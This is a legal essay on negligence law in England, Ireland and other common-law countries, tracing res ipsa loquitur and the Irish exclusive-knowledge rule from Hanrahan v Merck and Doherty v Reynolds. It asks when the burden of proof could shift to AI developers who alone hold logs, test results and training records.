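# Shifting the burden of proof to AI developers who alone hold the records of a harm

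## Burdens of proof and the records an AI developer holds

Negligence is the part of civil law that lets people recover money from someone whose carelessness injured them. In common-law countries such as England, Ireland, Canada and the United States, the injured person (the claimant) normally has to prove the case on the balance of probabilities, which means persuading the judge or jury that it is more likely than not. When an AI system is involved, much of the evidence may be held by the developer, the company that trained, tested and supplied the system. Courts faced this problem long before computers, in cases about falling barrels and colliding trains, and they found several ways to help a claimant who cannot see what happened on the defendant's side. These range from allowing the judge or jury to infer negligence from the accident itself to requiring the defendant to prove that it was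 not at fault.

*Res Ipsa Loquitur* (Trindade and Tan, 2000) lists four things a claimant must prove: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, it breached that duty by falling below the standard of a reasonable person, the breach caused the damage, and the damage was not too remote a consequence. Duty and damage seldom depend on hidden records, because whether a developer owes a duty to the people its system affects is largely a question of law, and claimants can prove their injuries from their own medical notes and wage slips. Breach is harder to prove without the developer's records, because it depends on what the developer knew, which tests it ran and what it decided when it read the results. For causation, a transcript may settle what the system did on the day, but the claimant must also show that things would have gone differently had the developer taken care, and the best evidence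 of that is likely to be in the developer's test results and version histories.

### Four degrees of help

Lawyers use "burden of proof" to mean two things. The legal burden, or onus of proof, is the duty to persuade the court on an issue, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The evidential burden is the need to produce evidence on an issue or risk an adverse finding. It can shift between the parties during a trial, while the legal burden stays with the same party.

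Prosser (1936), in *The Procedural Effect of Res Ipsa Loquitur*, defined the forms of help that American courts were then giving claimants. An inference is a conclusion that the court may, but need not, draw from circumstantial evidence. It only saves the claimant from early dismissal, so a defendant who calls no evidence might still win. A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that the court must draw once the claimant has shown certain facts, unless the defendant produces evidence against it. A defendant who produces none loses automatically, but substantial evidence in reply removes the presumption, and the claimant must again persuade the court. Under a reversed legal burden, the defendant has to show that its negligence probably did not cause the injury.

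Commonwealth judges tend to speak of an evidential burden on the defendant, which is between an inference and a presumption. It arises when the claimant has a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence for a finding in the claimant's favour if the defendant does not answer it. A defendant who stays silent will probably lose, as Trindade and Tan put it, though no rule requires the court to find for the claimant. This burden is hard to distinguish from a plain inference, and Prosser would have classed most such cases as inferences.

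Suppose an AI system steers a warehouse crane, and the crane drops a pallet on a worker. The worker proves that the system was in control and that cranes of this kind do not normally drop loads when the people responsible for the software take care. The developer answers with evidence of a freak power surge. After hearing all the evidence, the judge thinks carelessness with the software and the surge are equally likely causes.

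| Help the worker gets | If the developer had offered no evidence | With the evidence evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted inference | The court could find for either side | Developer wins |
| Evidential burden on the developer | Developer would probably lose | Developer wins |
| Rebuttable presumption | Developer would have to lose | Developer wins |
| Reversed legal burden | Developer would have to lose | Worker wins |

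Only a reversed legal burden changes who wins when the evidence is evenly balanced. Such cases are probably rare, and judges dislike deciding them on the burden of proof. In *Ng Chun Pui v Lee Chuen Tat* (1988), Lord Griffiths called resort to the burden "a poor way to decide a case". He was speaking for the Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries and territories. The middle column may matter more for AI claims, since it covers a defendant that has the records and stays silent.

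### Barrels, sugar and the thing that speaks for itself

Most of the argument over these forms of help has been about res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". Under this doctrine, a court can treat an accident as evidence of negligence if such accidents do not ordinarily happen without carelessness and the defendant controlled whatever caused this one.

On 18 July 1863, Joseph Byrne was walking down Scotland Road in Liverpool when a barrel of flour fell on him from the upper floor of Abel Boadle's shop. *The Law of Falling Objects* (Webb, 2007) reconstructs the case from law reports and newspapers. The accident left Byrne permanently lame, and he sued for £700. His witnesses had seen the barrel fall but did not know why. A jury set his damages at £50 in case he won on appeal, but the local judge dismissed the claim because there was no evidence of negligence.

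Byrne won his £50 in the Court of Exchequer in *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863). Chief Baron Pollock thought it "preposterous" that an injured passer-by should have to call witnesses from the warehouse. During the argument, Baron Bramwell had already said that the claimant has no means of finding out what happened, while the defendant knows the cause and "does not think fit to tell the jury". The same point about knowledge recurs in the later cases.

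The classic test came two years later in *Scott v The London and St. Katherine Docks Company* (1865), after six bags of sugar fell on a customs officer in the London docks. Chief Justice Erle said in the Exchequer Chamber that the defendant or its servants must have had the management of the thing that did the harm, and that the accident must be one that does not ordinarily happen if those in charge use proper care. If so, the accident is itself reasonable evidence of carelessness, "in the absence of explanation by the defendants". Erle did not think the customs officer had met this test, and dissented on the facts. The majority sent the case to a new trial, where, Trindade and Tan note, the court drew no inference of negligence.

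Both of Erle's conditions are hard to apply to AI. To decide whether the defendant had control, courts ask whether somebody else could have interfered. Trindade and Tan compare two English cases. In one, a gas meter exploded in the claimant's own outhouse, and the doctrine applied because nobody was likely to have tampered with the meter. In the other, a boy fell through the door of an express train, and the doctrine did not apply because any passenger could have meddled with the door. Many AI systems reach the public through a deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, such as a hospital or an employer. If the deployer wrote its own instructions for the model and connected it to other software, the developer can argue that somebody else could have interfered, as with the train door.

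Most people know roughly how barrels behave in the ordinary course of things but have no comparable experience of new software, though that can change. Courts were once reluctant to apply the doctrine to air crashes, but in the Privy Council's *George v. Eagle Air Services Ltd* (2009) Lord Mance applied it to a light aircraft because aircraft, even small ones, do not usually crash. Expert witnesses can sometimes supply knowledge that ordinary people lack.

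The doctrine also applies only when the cause of the accident is unknown. In a 1950 bus case, the passengers' side proved that the company had not looked after its tyres properly, so the House of Lords decided the claim on that proof and did not need the doctrine. The doctrine may likewise no longer apply once a claimant obtains a developer's full records, whether those records help or hurt the claim.

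Bramwell's point about knowledge is not one of the doctrine's conditions. The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore considered it the doctrine's real justification, but Prosser replied that courts had applied the doctrine against defendants who were dead or could produce no evidence at all. Ireland has a separate rule based on exclusive knowledge, set out in *Hanrahan v Merck*, under which the burden of proof on an element of a claim can pass to a defendant who alone is able to prove it.

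### The dispute over its effect

The report of *Byrne v. Boadle* can support several views of which of the four forms of help the doctrine gives. The law reporter who summarised the case wrote that because the barrel fell, the defendant had "the onus of proving" that his negligence had not caused the accident, which reads like a reversed legal burden. Baron Channell, however, spoke only of evidence that would entitle the claimant to a verdict if nobody answered it.

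American courts mostly settled on the weakest reading. In *Sweeney v. Erving* (1913), a patient with an X-ray burn wanted the jury told that the burn obliged her doctor to disprove negligence. The U.S. Supreme Court refused, holding that the facts of such an accident "warrant the inference of negligence" but do not compel it. Missouri's courts repeatedly reversed the legal burden from 1909 until 1932, when the state's supreme court overruled those cases. California chose the middle reading by statute. The lawyers Wilkinson and Torkzadeh explain that section 646 of its Evidence Code creates a presumption that vanishes once the defendant brings evidence that could support a finding in its favour, although the jury may still draw an inference from the same facts. Webb reports that the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, now lists the inference as the majority rule and the presumption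 as the minority one, and leaves out the reversed burden.

English judges disagreed about whether the burden shifted. In *Henderson v Henry E Jenkins and Sons* (1970), the House of Lords found the owners of a lorry liable after a corroded brake pipe failed and the runaway lorry killed a man. Lord Pearson wrote that "the formal burden of proof does not shift", but two judges who agreed with him on the result said that it did. The legal scholar Patrick Atiyah argued in 1972 that English courts often reversed the burden in practice but were reluctant to admit it. *Ng Chun Pui v Lee Chuen Tat* largely settled the question. A coach in Hong Kong had crossed the central reservation and hit a bus, and its driver explained that an untraced car had cut in front of him. The trial judge found the defendants liable because he thought they had to disprove negligence and had not done so. Hong Kong's Court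 of Appeal held that he was wrong, and the Privy Council agreed, holding that the burden of proving negligence rests on the claimant throughout. Canada's Supreme Court later declared the doctrine itself expired, but still allowed inferences from circumstantial evidence.

So a claimant in most of these countries cannot count on res ipsa loquitur to shift the legal burden, but the doctrine can still win a case against a defendant who offers no explanation. In *George*, a mechanic died in a crash while travelling on his employer's plane. The employer successfully objected to the admission of an official accident report, then gave no explanation of its own. The Privy Council held the employer liable because it had failed to displace the inference of negligence raised by the crash. Williams (2009), in *Res ipsa loquitur still speaks*, insists that this was only an inference, but repeats the observation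 that an ordinary litigant may often see no difference between that and a reversed burden. A developer that did not answer a prima facie case would run the same risk of being held liable.

Trindade and Tan disagreed about whether to reverse the legal burden of proof. Tan favoured reversal where the defendant has a monopoly of knowledge, because it makes the party that knows the cause explain it, while Trindade preferred to keep the ordinary rules of evidence. Both saw two drawbacks. A claimant whose only evidence was the accident itself would be better off than one with eyewitnesses, who would still bear the legal burden. A careful defendant who knew no more about the cause than the claimant would also lose, since calling the accident inexplicable is not enough. Trindade and Tan expected such defendants to be rare, but they may not be rare among AI developers, because a company can have a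 complete record of an exchange and still be unable to explain why its model produced a particular answer.

### The developer's records, and who else has them

Interaction logs, which record what people typed and what the system answered, are the best proof of what the system did, but they can be deleted quickly. Many deployers use OpenAI's models through its API, a connection that lets their own software send requests. OpenAI keeps its monitoring logs of that traffic for up to 30 days by default, and longer where the law requires it or where it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. It also stores conversation objects until the customer deletes them, but it stores no content from audio transcription. A claimant who first sees a lawyer three months after the injury may therefore find that the developer has deleted its copy.

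Sometimes the developer has no log of the exchange. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it will not keep prompts or responses after processing a request. The announcement also previews a monitoring scheme in which the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls, and OpenAI receives only a limited signal when automated checks detect a risk. The deployer may then have the only log, in which case a rule that shifts the burden of proof to a developer with exclusive knowledge would not apply to the log.

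Consumer chats last longer. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a saved chat stays in the account until the user deletes it or a workspace policy removes it. OpenAI schedules chats that users delete for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations. It may keep temporary chats for up to 30 days. Administrators of business and university accounts can set the retention period themselves. A user who sues over advice from ChatGPT will therefore often have the transcript already, but a stranger whom that user injured will not.

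A developer can hold evidence that even a complete transcript lacks. For example, OpenAI's API monitoring logs may include the output of classifiers, which are programs that score messages for signs of misuse. A high score before an accident could help prove that the developer had warning of the danger, which is relevant to whether it breached its duty.

Model versions and settings matter because one product name can cover a series of models. A claimant needs to know which one was running, and whether a later version cured the fault. OpenAI gives many of its API models dated names, so a deployer that asked for a dated version can find the date in its own code. The deployer also has whatever instructions it wrote for the model. The developer has the change history and the settings of its own safety filters. The 30-day periods govern customers' content and not internal files of this sort, which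 a developer can keep or discard as it likes unless a law or a court order intervenes. (European Union law lays down some duties to keep logs.)

Training data could show that a model was trained on bad examples, or on hardly any cases like the claimant's. Developers have more exclusive control over this data than over their other records. Data suppliers may have some of it, but they are unlikely to know what the developer kept, filtered or weighted. The main exception is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular job. A deployer that fine-tunes through OpenAI's API supplies the examples itself, and the uploaded files remain until someone deletes them.

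Evaluations, the tests a developer runs before and after release, are probably the most valuable records for proving breach. A bad result that the developer read and ignored is close to direct proof of carelessness, and the absence of an obvious test can be nearly as damaging. An outside evaluator will also have its own findings, though its contract may stop it from volunteering them. A regulator may have received a report, and deployers can run their own tests. But these parties may not know about internal tests that the developer never shared.

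Incident reports can prove that the developer knew of earlier failures. They also help answer Erle's question about the ordinary course of things, since a court can hardly judge whether a failure is unusual without knowing roughly how often it happens. Each injured person knows about one incident and each deployer about its own, so only the developer can count incidents across all its customers, unless the law makes developers report them to a regulator.

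When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone can download the model and run it. The claimant's expert can then run the same prompt thousands of times and test small changes to it. The expert still needs the original prompt and settings, which are held by whoever ran the model, and even then may not reproduce the exact answer, because answers can vary from run to run. The developer may have no log of the exchange and may never have heard of the accident, so it could know less than the claimant about what the system did. It still holds the records of how it chose its training data and its unpublished test results, which the downloaded weights don't include.

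## Hanrahan v Merck: when the defendant's exclusive knowledge moves the onus in Ireland

The Irish rule on exclusive knowledge comes from *Hanrahan v. Merck Sharp and Dohme (Ireland) Ltd*, a dispute between a farming family and a drug company. Henchy (1988) stated the rule for a three-judge Supreme Court as an exception to the ordinary onus of proof, covering matters that lie "pre-eminently within the defendants' knowledge". He refused to apply it to the family's case, but they won much of their appeal on the evidence.

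### The farm and the factory

Mary Hanrahan owned a dairy farm of about 264 acres near Carrick-on-Suir in County Tipperary, which her son John managed. In March 1976 Merck opened a pharmaceutical factory about a mile away, where it stored and used large quantities of toxic chemicals and incinerated the waste. The family complained that between about 1978 and 1983 the factory's emissions caused foul smells, made them ill, sickened and killed their cattle, and damaged their plants.

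Mary, John and John's wife Selina began their action in 1982. The trial opened in February 1985 and lasted 47 days. That August the High Court dismissed the whole claim, mainly because the judge was not satisfied that the factory had caused the harm.

The family had pleaded negligence, but the headnote to the Supreme Court of Ireland's *Hanrahan v Merck Sharp Dohme (Ireland) Ltd* (1988) records that both courts treated the case as one of nuisance. Nuisance is unreasonable interference with a neighbour's use of land. The claimant must prove the harm and its cause but not carelessness, so even a carefully run factory can be liable. The trial judge had accepted that people, animals and plants on the farm had suffered. That left causation as the only element on which shifting the onus could have helped the family.

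### The argument about the onus

The Hanrahans argued that once they had shown the harm, Merck should have to prove that its emissions were not responsible. Henchy answered, at paragraph 20, that claimants must ordinarily prove every element of their claim and defendants need not disprove anything. He said courts seemed to have made exceptions only for an element that the defendant was far better placed to know about. He gave res ipsa loquitur as an example, and reasoned that it would be "palpably unfair" to make claimants prove something beyond their reach and "peculiarly within the range of the defendant's capacity of proof".

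This explanation treats res ipsa loquitur as a rule that moves the legal burden, although the Privy Council rejected that view in *Ng Chun Pui* in the same year. The law firm McGarr Solicitors writes that Irish lawyers generally read the doctrine as moving the legal burden. The defendant must prove that it took all reasonable care, but does not have to prove how the accident happened. The Supreme Court considered the reasonable care requirement again in *Doherty v. Reynolds & Anor* (Keane, 2004).

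In paragraph 21 Henchy explained why the exception did not cover the Hanrahans. They had difficulty proving their case, particularly causation, but "mere difficulty of proof" does not move the onus. He accepted as normal in litigation that many claims fail because the claimant lacks full information about what the defendant did. The onus moves only when it would be "fundamentally unjust" to leave it with the claimant.

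He added that the family's argument would have been "more sustainable" if they had needed to prove Merck's negligence. He did not say why, but it is probably because a company's care in running its plant is largely an internal matter, whereas its emissions affect other people's land, and the family's own doctors and vets could examine those effects. Merck also did not hold all the evidence on causation, since, as he observed later in the judgment, readings taken at the factory were not necessarily a sound guide to conditions elsewhere in the valley.

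His last reason was procedural. Merck had given full discovery of its documents and had answered the family's requests for details of its case, as well as their interrogatories, which are written questions one side puts to the other before trial. He thought the Hanrahans therefore could not complain that their lack of knowledge made the ordinary onus unfair.

This raises the question of when a court should measure the claimant's ignorance. A passage in vLex's *Merriman v Greenhills Foods Ltd*, a later Irish case, describes res ipsa loquitur as a way to do justice when the important facts are "at the outset unknown" to the claimant. Henchy looked instead at what the claimants could know after the pre-trial exchanges. If his approach is right, the exclusive-knowledge principle mostly helps with facts that discovery cannot supply, such as unrecorded decisions that the defendant's staff could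 explain in court. An AI developer could then weaken a request to move the onus by handing over its records.

The family also relied on Article 40.3 of the Irish Constitution, which obliges the State to protect citizens' persons and property. They said that the law would not properly vindicate these rights if they had to prove causation. Henchy agreed that the law of nuisance helps the State to perform this duty, but he knew of no case where a court had used the Article to change the onus of proof. People who sue for an established civil wrong normally have to accept its limits. He left open a different answer where the existing law is "basically ineffective" to protect the right, but the Hanrahans had not alleged that it was.

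The Article's wording did not help them either. It requires the State to defend personal rights only "as far as practicable", and to vindicate property rights only "in the case of injustice done". He reasoned that the claimant must therefore prove that an injustice occurred and that the defendant caused it. At paragraph 26 he upheld the trial judge's ruling on the onus.

### What the family won on the evidence

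An Irish appeal court will rarely overturn a trial judge's view of which witnesses to believe, but it can draw its own inferences from the facts the judge found. The two sides agreed about most of what had happened on the farm, so the Supreme Court could decide for itself whether the factory had probably caused it.

The claim over smells was the easiest to decide. Merck admitted receiving more than 200 complaints about them, and the trial judge had accepted that the family's objections were reasonable but refused damages because he thought the smells were not bad enough. Henchy held that this was a mistake of law, because a smell can be a nuisance without damaging anyone's health, and that all three claimants were entitled to compensation.

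A professor of medicine who had treated John Hanrahan for four and a half years thought that a toxic substance had probably caused his lung disease, provided other evidence showed that chemicals from a nearby source were reaching the farm. Merck called no doctor to contradict the professor. The trial judge rejected his opinion because John's family doctor had not testified and nobody else in the family had reported similar symptoms, but the Supreme Court found neither reason good enough.

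The cattle were the largest part of the claim. Merck relied on measurements by a government chemist, who had found that acid vapours on the farm were well within accepted guidelines, though three and a half times as concentrated as on adjoining land. It also blamed the animals' illnesses on parasites and bad farming. But the herd had thrived before the emissions began, and all five vets who regularly treated it blamed toxic emissions. Merck had run its incinerator for long periods at temperatures too low to destroy the waste, in breach of its planning permission. The illnesses also seemed too severe and varied to have natural causes.

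Henchy concluded that Merck's scientific evidence showed only what "could or should have happened", and that theory could not displace proven facts. This comes close to assuming the answer, because the parties disputed whether the damage was toxic. But his conclusion did not depend on that remark alone, and the evidence from the vets and about the incinerator would have been good whatever approach he took. An AI developer that answers a well-documented injury with good average test scores might face a similar objection.

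Some of the family's claims failed. Mary could not say what illness she blamed on the factory, no medical evidence linked Selina's illness to the emissions, and the evidence about plants was too vague for a separate award. The Supreme Court sent the successful claims back to the High Court to assess damages and to decide how much of the cattle's illness the factory had caused. The Hanrahans still bore the ordinary onus of proving causation, and they met it by asking the court to draw inferences from circumstantial evidence.

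### Oil on a road in Limerick

On 6 November 1995 Liam Rothwell's BMW skidded on oil near Daly's Cross in County Limerick and hit an oncoming vehicle. Nobody identified the driver who spilled the oil. Rothwell sued the Motor Insurers' Bureau of Ireland, which insurers set up and which pays for injuries caused by untraced drivers. Hardiman (2003), in *Rothwell v Motor Insurer’s Bureau of Ireland*, describes a slick about 50 feet long that probably contained no more than a couple of pints of fuel.

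Rothwell's engineer thought the diesel had most likely spilled from a lorry with a loose or missing fuel cap as it braked or accelerated. That did not prove negligence. The driver might have failed to close the cap, but a stranger might have taken it, or staff at a fuel depot might have put it back badly in a way that was hard to see. The High Court judge found that the spill could have happened with or without carelessness, and that "there is no way of knowing what happened".

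He still found for Rothwell. He thought that Rothwell would not have had to exclude every innocent explanation if the police had traced the driver, and that the agreement between the bureau and the government was not supposed to leave victims of untraced drivers worse off. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the agreement made the bureau liable only if the untraced driver had been negligent, and that Rothwell still bore the onus of proving negligence.

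According to McGarr Solicitors' *MRSA*, a blog post on hospital infections, Hardiman repeated the requirement that the matter must be "peculiarly within the Defendant's capacity for proof". The bureau had no such capacity, because it knew as little about the lorry as Rothwell did. Reversing the onus would have produced no new evidence and would only have changed who lost because of the lack of evidence. There may be good reasons to make insurers pay for accidents that nobody can explain, but they concern who should bear a loss and do not depend on what the defendant knows.

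The best argument for Rothwell is that the lorry driver had exclusive knowledge and the bureau was standing in the driver's place. The Supreme Court's decision means that the knowledge must belong to the defendant being sued. An AI developer could use the same reasoning if a hospital had the only log of an exchange, at least about the system's output. The case is an imperfect test of this point, because with so many innocent explanations available, Rothwell might also have struggled against a driver whom the police had found.

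McGarr Solicitors contrast the bureau with a hospital whose patient catches MRSA, a bacterial infection that resists many antibiotics. A hospital controls its premises and staff. The firm argues that if a patient proves the infection and general failures of hygiene, the hospital can answer an inference that it was negligent.

### A request to reverse the onus on causation

Anne Marie Quinn was born in Limerick in May 1990 with severe brain damage. The health board and the consultant who managed the pregnancy eventually stopped disputing that they had been negligent and should have delivered her earlier, but they denied that earlier delivery would have helped. Her experts said that a failing placenta had slowly starved her brain of oxygen until birth at 39 weeks, so delivery by week 35 would have prevented all or most of the damage. The defence experts said that a sudden injury between weeks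 28 and 30 had already caused the damage.

The trial judge preferred the defence account, largely because of a Swedish specialist's evidence about the timing of the injury. The specialist relied on an MRI scan made ten years after the birth. Kearns (2005) dismissed the appeal in *Quinn (A Minor) v. Mid Western Health Board and O'Sullivan*. The family had not shown that their own theory was more likely, and they still had to show that the damage would not have occurred but for the negligence. The Irish Times reported in *Brain-damaged girl's appeal dismissed* that the defence's legal costs were about €700,000 and that the parents might have to pay them.

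*Untangling the threads* (Ahern, 2024) explains that Quinn's lawyers relied on *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services*, an English case about workers with an asbestos cancer. The workers could not prove which employer's dust had caused the disease, so the House of Lords held employers liable for materially increasing the risk. At the time of *Quinn*, some lawyers thought this approach required defendants to prove that they had not caused the harm. Kearns would not shift the burden in this way. According to the headnote, such an important change would need a full court (more judges than the three who heard the appeal) or perhaps legislation.

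In a passage that Ahern quotes, he was willing to adopt another test if defendants with a substantial connection to an injury were escaping liability because claimants could not prove causation, but he was not convinced that this was happening. The passage matches the Canadian Supreme Court's wording in *Snell v Farrell*, which allowed judges to infer causation.

In *Quinn*, experts for both sides could study the same MRI scan, so the case does not settle what should happen when the defendant alone can prove what caused an injury. The decision is harder to accept because nobody performed an ultrasound scan during the pregnancy. On the family's case, proper scanning would have revealed the baby's poor growth at around week 30. Scans might also have helped to date the injury. If so, the defendants' negligence contributed to the lack of evidence from which they later benefited. The same could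 happen if an AI developer skipped a test that would have shown whether a fault was present.

Ahern suggests another way to help such claimants. English courts sometimes accept proof that the defendant's negligence made a more than negligible contribution to the injury, even if the claimant cannot show that it was decisive. She thinks Irish judges might accept this more readily than shifting the onus, because it reduces what the claimant must prove but keeps the onus on the claimant. As of November 2024, they had not considered it.

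### Irish decisions since then

Geoghegan (2008), in *Cosgrove -v- Ryan & anor*, read the exclusive-knowledge principle cautiously. Thomas Cosgrove was harvesting silage when the chute of his machine touched a power line belonging to the Electricity Supply Board (ESB). The chute was about 13 feet high, and the ESB's internal documents gave 15 feet as the normal height for such a line. The ESB called none of its employees as witnesses. Its lawyer suggested late in the trial that sloping ground had raised the chute, but the outside engineer who testified for the company had never visited the field.

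The High Court dismissed the claim because Cosgrove had not measured the slope. The Supreme Court reversed, holding the ESB 75 per cent responsible and Cosgrove responsible for the rest because he had not watched the chute. Geoghegan said that the onus of proving negligence is always on the claimant, but that a claimant need not exclude every possible innocent explanation. An unanswered prima facie case usually succeeds. The ESB was entitled to keep its staff out of the witness box, but doing so affected the inferences a court could draw.

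He classed Henchy's remarks about negligence as obiter dicta, comments a judge did not need to make to decide the case and that do not bind later courts. But he saw in them "a clear hint" that how much proof a negligence case requires may depend on fundamental justice. On this reading, the defendant's knowledge makes the claimant's task easier without necessarily moving the legal burden. Cosgrove won without a shift in the burden, by relying on the ESB's own document and the ESB's silence. A claimant who had obtained one damaging record from an AI developer might be able to win the same way.

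Some courts have gone further. The headnote of *Lindsay v Mid Western Health Board*, a medical case, lists *Hanrahan* among the decisions the court applied. More recently, according to Casemine's commentary on *Kirby v Hotel Kilkenny*, the court held that once a claimant had proved a slip on liquid, the hotel had to prove that it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the accident. The hotel's written procedures required checks every 30 minutes, but it produced no evidence that anyone had followed them just before the fall. The burden of proof shifted on the element of carelessness, as Henchy's comments would suggest.

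The burden of proving causation has been harder to shift. In 2021, a shipping company lost its claim over a grounded vessel because it had not established that the port caused the accident, according to The Irish Times' *Court dismisses action over shipping accident at Drogheda Port*. The judge cited *Quinn* for what the company had to prove.

The Court of Appeal was more generous in *Moorehouse v Governor of Wheatfield Prison* (Costello, 2020), the appeal of a prisoner whose injury claim had failed in the High Court. Decisis' summary, *Personal injuries claim against prison should not have been dismissed*, records findings that the prison was negligent over his use of a machine. The court saw "no reason in principle" why a judge could not, in the interests of justice, infer causation for an honest claimant who gives an unreliable account of events, though this would still be only an inference.

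In *C. (A Minor) -v- Health Service Executive* (Simons, 2026), the claimant's side held the missing evidence. Ireland's public health service admitted that staff at a Kilkenny hospital had negligently failed to measure a baby's head on certain visits, but it did not admit that this had caused her brain injury. It suspected a genetic condition and wanted to test the child and her parents. The High Court halted the claim until they agreed to testing. *Bad medicine* (Hayes, 2026) calls this the first judgment of its kind in Irish law. According to a summary by the law firm DWF, *Irish High Court confirms defendants right to genetic testing* (2026), the judge said that there is no presumption of causation in medical negligence even when the defendant admits its breach.

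This resembles Henchy's reliance on discovery. When one side has the evidence, Irish judges seem to prefer giving the other side access to it over shifting the onus. That works only if the access is good enough. Decisis' *Proposed interrogatory in vaccine claim raised a number of contested issues* reports that the High Court refused to let a claimant with narcolepsy ask about a vaccine developer's comparison of adverse events from its vaccine and another. The judge thought that the question raised contested issues and that refusing it would cause no injustice.

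A claimant who is refused discovery could argue that the onus should move after all, because the availability of discovery is what made the ordinary rule fair in *Hanrahan*. McGarr Solicitors doubt that this would succeed. A 1999 change to the court rules made discovery harder to obtain, and the firm expects that judges who restrict access to a defendant's documents will also be reluctant to impose a presumption on the defendant. Whether courts would accept the argument matters for AI claims, because a developer may be reluctant to hand over its internal test results.

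### The conditions for a shift

No single judgment sets out a complete test, but the decisions suggest that a claimant who wants the onus to pass should be able to show four things:

1. The request is limited to a particular element that the claimant would otherwise have to prove.
2. That element is beyond the claimant's reach, even with the documents and answers that the court will make the defendant provide.
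3. The defendant being sued is itself in a special position to prove the truth about it.
4. Leaving the onus with the claimant would be fundamentally unjust, and not merely difficult or expensive for the claimant.

A claimant has the best chance of meeting these conditions when seeking to shift the burden of proof on carelessness. To shift it on causation, the claimant would also have to persuade the court that *Quinn* does not cover a defendant with exclusive knowledge, or ask a larger panel of the Supreme Court to change the law.

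## Doherty v Reynolds: what a defendant must prove once the onus has moved

A defendant who bears the burden of proof can win without knowing what caused the accident. The Irish law on this comes mainly from two hospital cases, *Lindsay v Mid-Western Health Board* (1993) and *Doherty v Reynolds* (2004). In both, the patient was unconscious when the harm allegedly occurred, and the hospital could not prove how it had happened.

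### An injured arm after stomach surgery

On 13 December 1996, Christopher Doherty, an electrician and service engineer from County Galway, had an operation at St James's Hospital in Dublin to tighten a loose valve at the end of his gullet. He had suffered from acid reflux for about five years. The surgeon began with keyhole surgery but switched to open surgery partway through. Doherty went home five days later with severe pain in his right arm and shoulder, well away from the site of the operation. Nothing helped much until he had treatment in London six years later.

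Doherty sued the surgeon and the hospital. In *Doherty v. Reynolds & Anor* (2004), the trial judge in the High Court of Ireland, Diarmuid O'Donovan, had to choose between two diagnoses. Doherty's neurologist, Peter Harvey, diagnosed a traction injury, a stretching of the nerves between the neck and the shoulder. He thought Doherty's arm had probably fallen off the operating table while Doherty was under anaesthetic. The defence neurologist, Michael Hutchinson, diagnosed brachial neuritis, a nerve condition of uncertain cause that occasionally follows surgery. Both sides agreed that nobody was to blame if Hutchinson was right.

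Hutchinson could not conceive of such a severe traction injury happening in an operating theatre, and compared it to an injury from coming off a motorbike. But he conceded that Doherty would be a unique case of neuritis. The pain of neuritis normally begins a week or two after the event that triggers it and fades within a month. The judge found that Doherty's pain had begun as soon as the anaesthetic wore off and had lasted more than six years. Hutchinson had also assumed in his first report that Doherty left hospital without symptoms. O'Donovan thought Hutchinson had approached the question with a closed mind, and gave eight reasons for preferring Harvey's diagnosis.

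### The notes and the missing memories

Hutchinson had relied on the hospital's notes, which contained no complaint about the arm. The junior doctor who discharged Doherty had written that he was well and had no complaints. Doherty, his wife and a priest who was visiting testified that he was in agony that morning, and the priest had to help him out of his pyjamas. O'Donovan believed them. He thought the doctor was honest but might have had another patient in mind, and that nurses looking after a stomach patient might not have bothered to write down complaints about a shoulder.

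The recorded times were also inconsistent. A ward nurse wrote that Doherty returned from the recovery room at 6 p.m., but the recovery nurse was still noting her observations of him at 6.20. His brother-in-law, who had found the bed empty at about 5.45, estimated that Doherty came back between 8.30 and 9. The hospital neither challenged this evidence nor explained the gap. O'Donovan still accepted some of the notes. He preferred them to Doherty's memory of when a doctor replaced a faulty pain pump, because a nurse was very unlikely to record the change a day before it happened.

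The theatre staff testified about what they normally did. Rails on the trolley kept an anaesthetised patient's arms from falling. When the rails came off, staff secured the patient with pillow slips while an attendant stood against the table. The anaesthetist added that Doherty had a drip in his right hand, which would have come out if the arm had moved as Harvey described. Staff would then have stopped the operation, put the drip back and made a note, but there was no such note. Only the sister in charge remembered anything about the operation, because the surgeon had asked her about it a month later, and she had been covering a second theatre while it took place.

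O'Donovan accepted that the injury could not have happened if the staff had followed these procedures. But he held that witnesses who remembered nothing could prove only what should happen in "an ideal hospital situation". He also noted that the scrub nurse, the circulating nurse and the attendant had not testified. He cleared the surgeon, who was not responsible for positioning the patient, and found the hospital liable.

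### The two ways of answering

O'Donovan believed he was applying *Lindsay*. The Supreme Court of Ireland's *Doherty v. Reynolds & Anor* (2004) recounts the facts of that case. An eight-year-old girl had her appendix removed under general anaesthetic. She began to wake normally, then had several seizures and fell into a coma with irreversible brain damage. The High Court did not accept her lawyers' theory that she had lost oxygen during the operation. It still awarded damages under res ipsa loquitur because the hospital's explanation, a viral infection, was speculation.

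The Supreme Court agreed that the hospital had to answer, but Mr Justice O'Flaherty said it could do so in two ways:

1. It could prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the injury came about in a particular manner unconnected with the anaesthetic.
2. It could establish that there was no negligence "from beginning to end" of the anaesthetic procedure.

The hospital failed on the first but succeeded "decisively" on the second, so the girl again had to prove negligence. O'Flaherty thought it would be unjust to find a defendant negligent merely because it could not prove an explanation, since medicine cannot yet explain everything. He also accepted that a defendant may offer remote possibilities such as the viral theory, which here gave some support to the evidence that the staff had taken care.

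The same approach applies outside hospitals. In 1996, the Supreme Court held that the owner of a stray horse that collided with a vehicle on a public road did not have to do more than disprove negligence (The Irish Times, *Defendant owner of stray animal need not go further than disproving negligence*).

English law makes the first answer easier. In *Ratcliffe v Plymouth & Torbay Health Authority & Anor* (1998), in the England and Wales Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Brooke said that a defendant's innocent explanation must be plausible but need not be more likely than any other. An AI developer in England might therefore rebut an inference of negligence by pointing to a plausible fault in the deployer's software. Under *Lindsay*, the developer would have to prove that this fault probably caused the accident, or prove that it took care. Brooke also required a defendant giving the second answer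 to prove care on the balance of probabilities.

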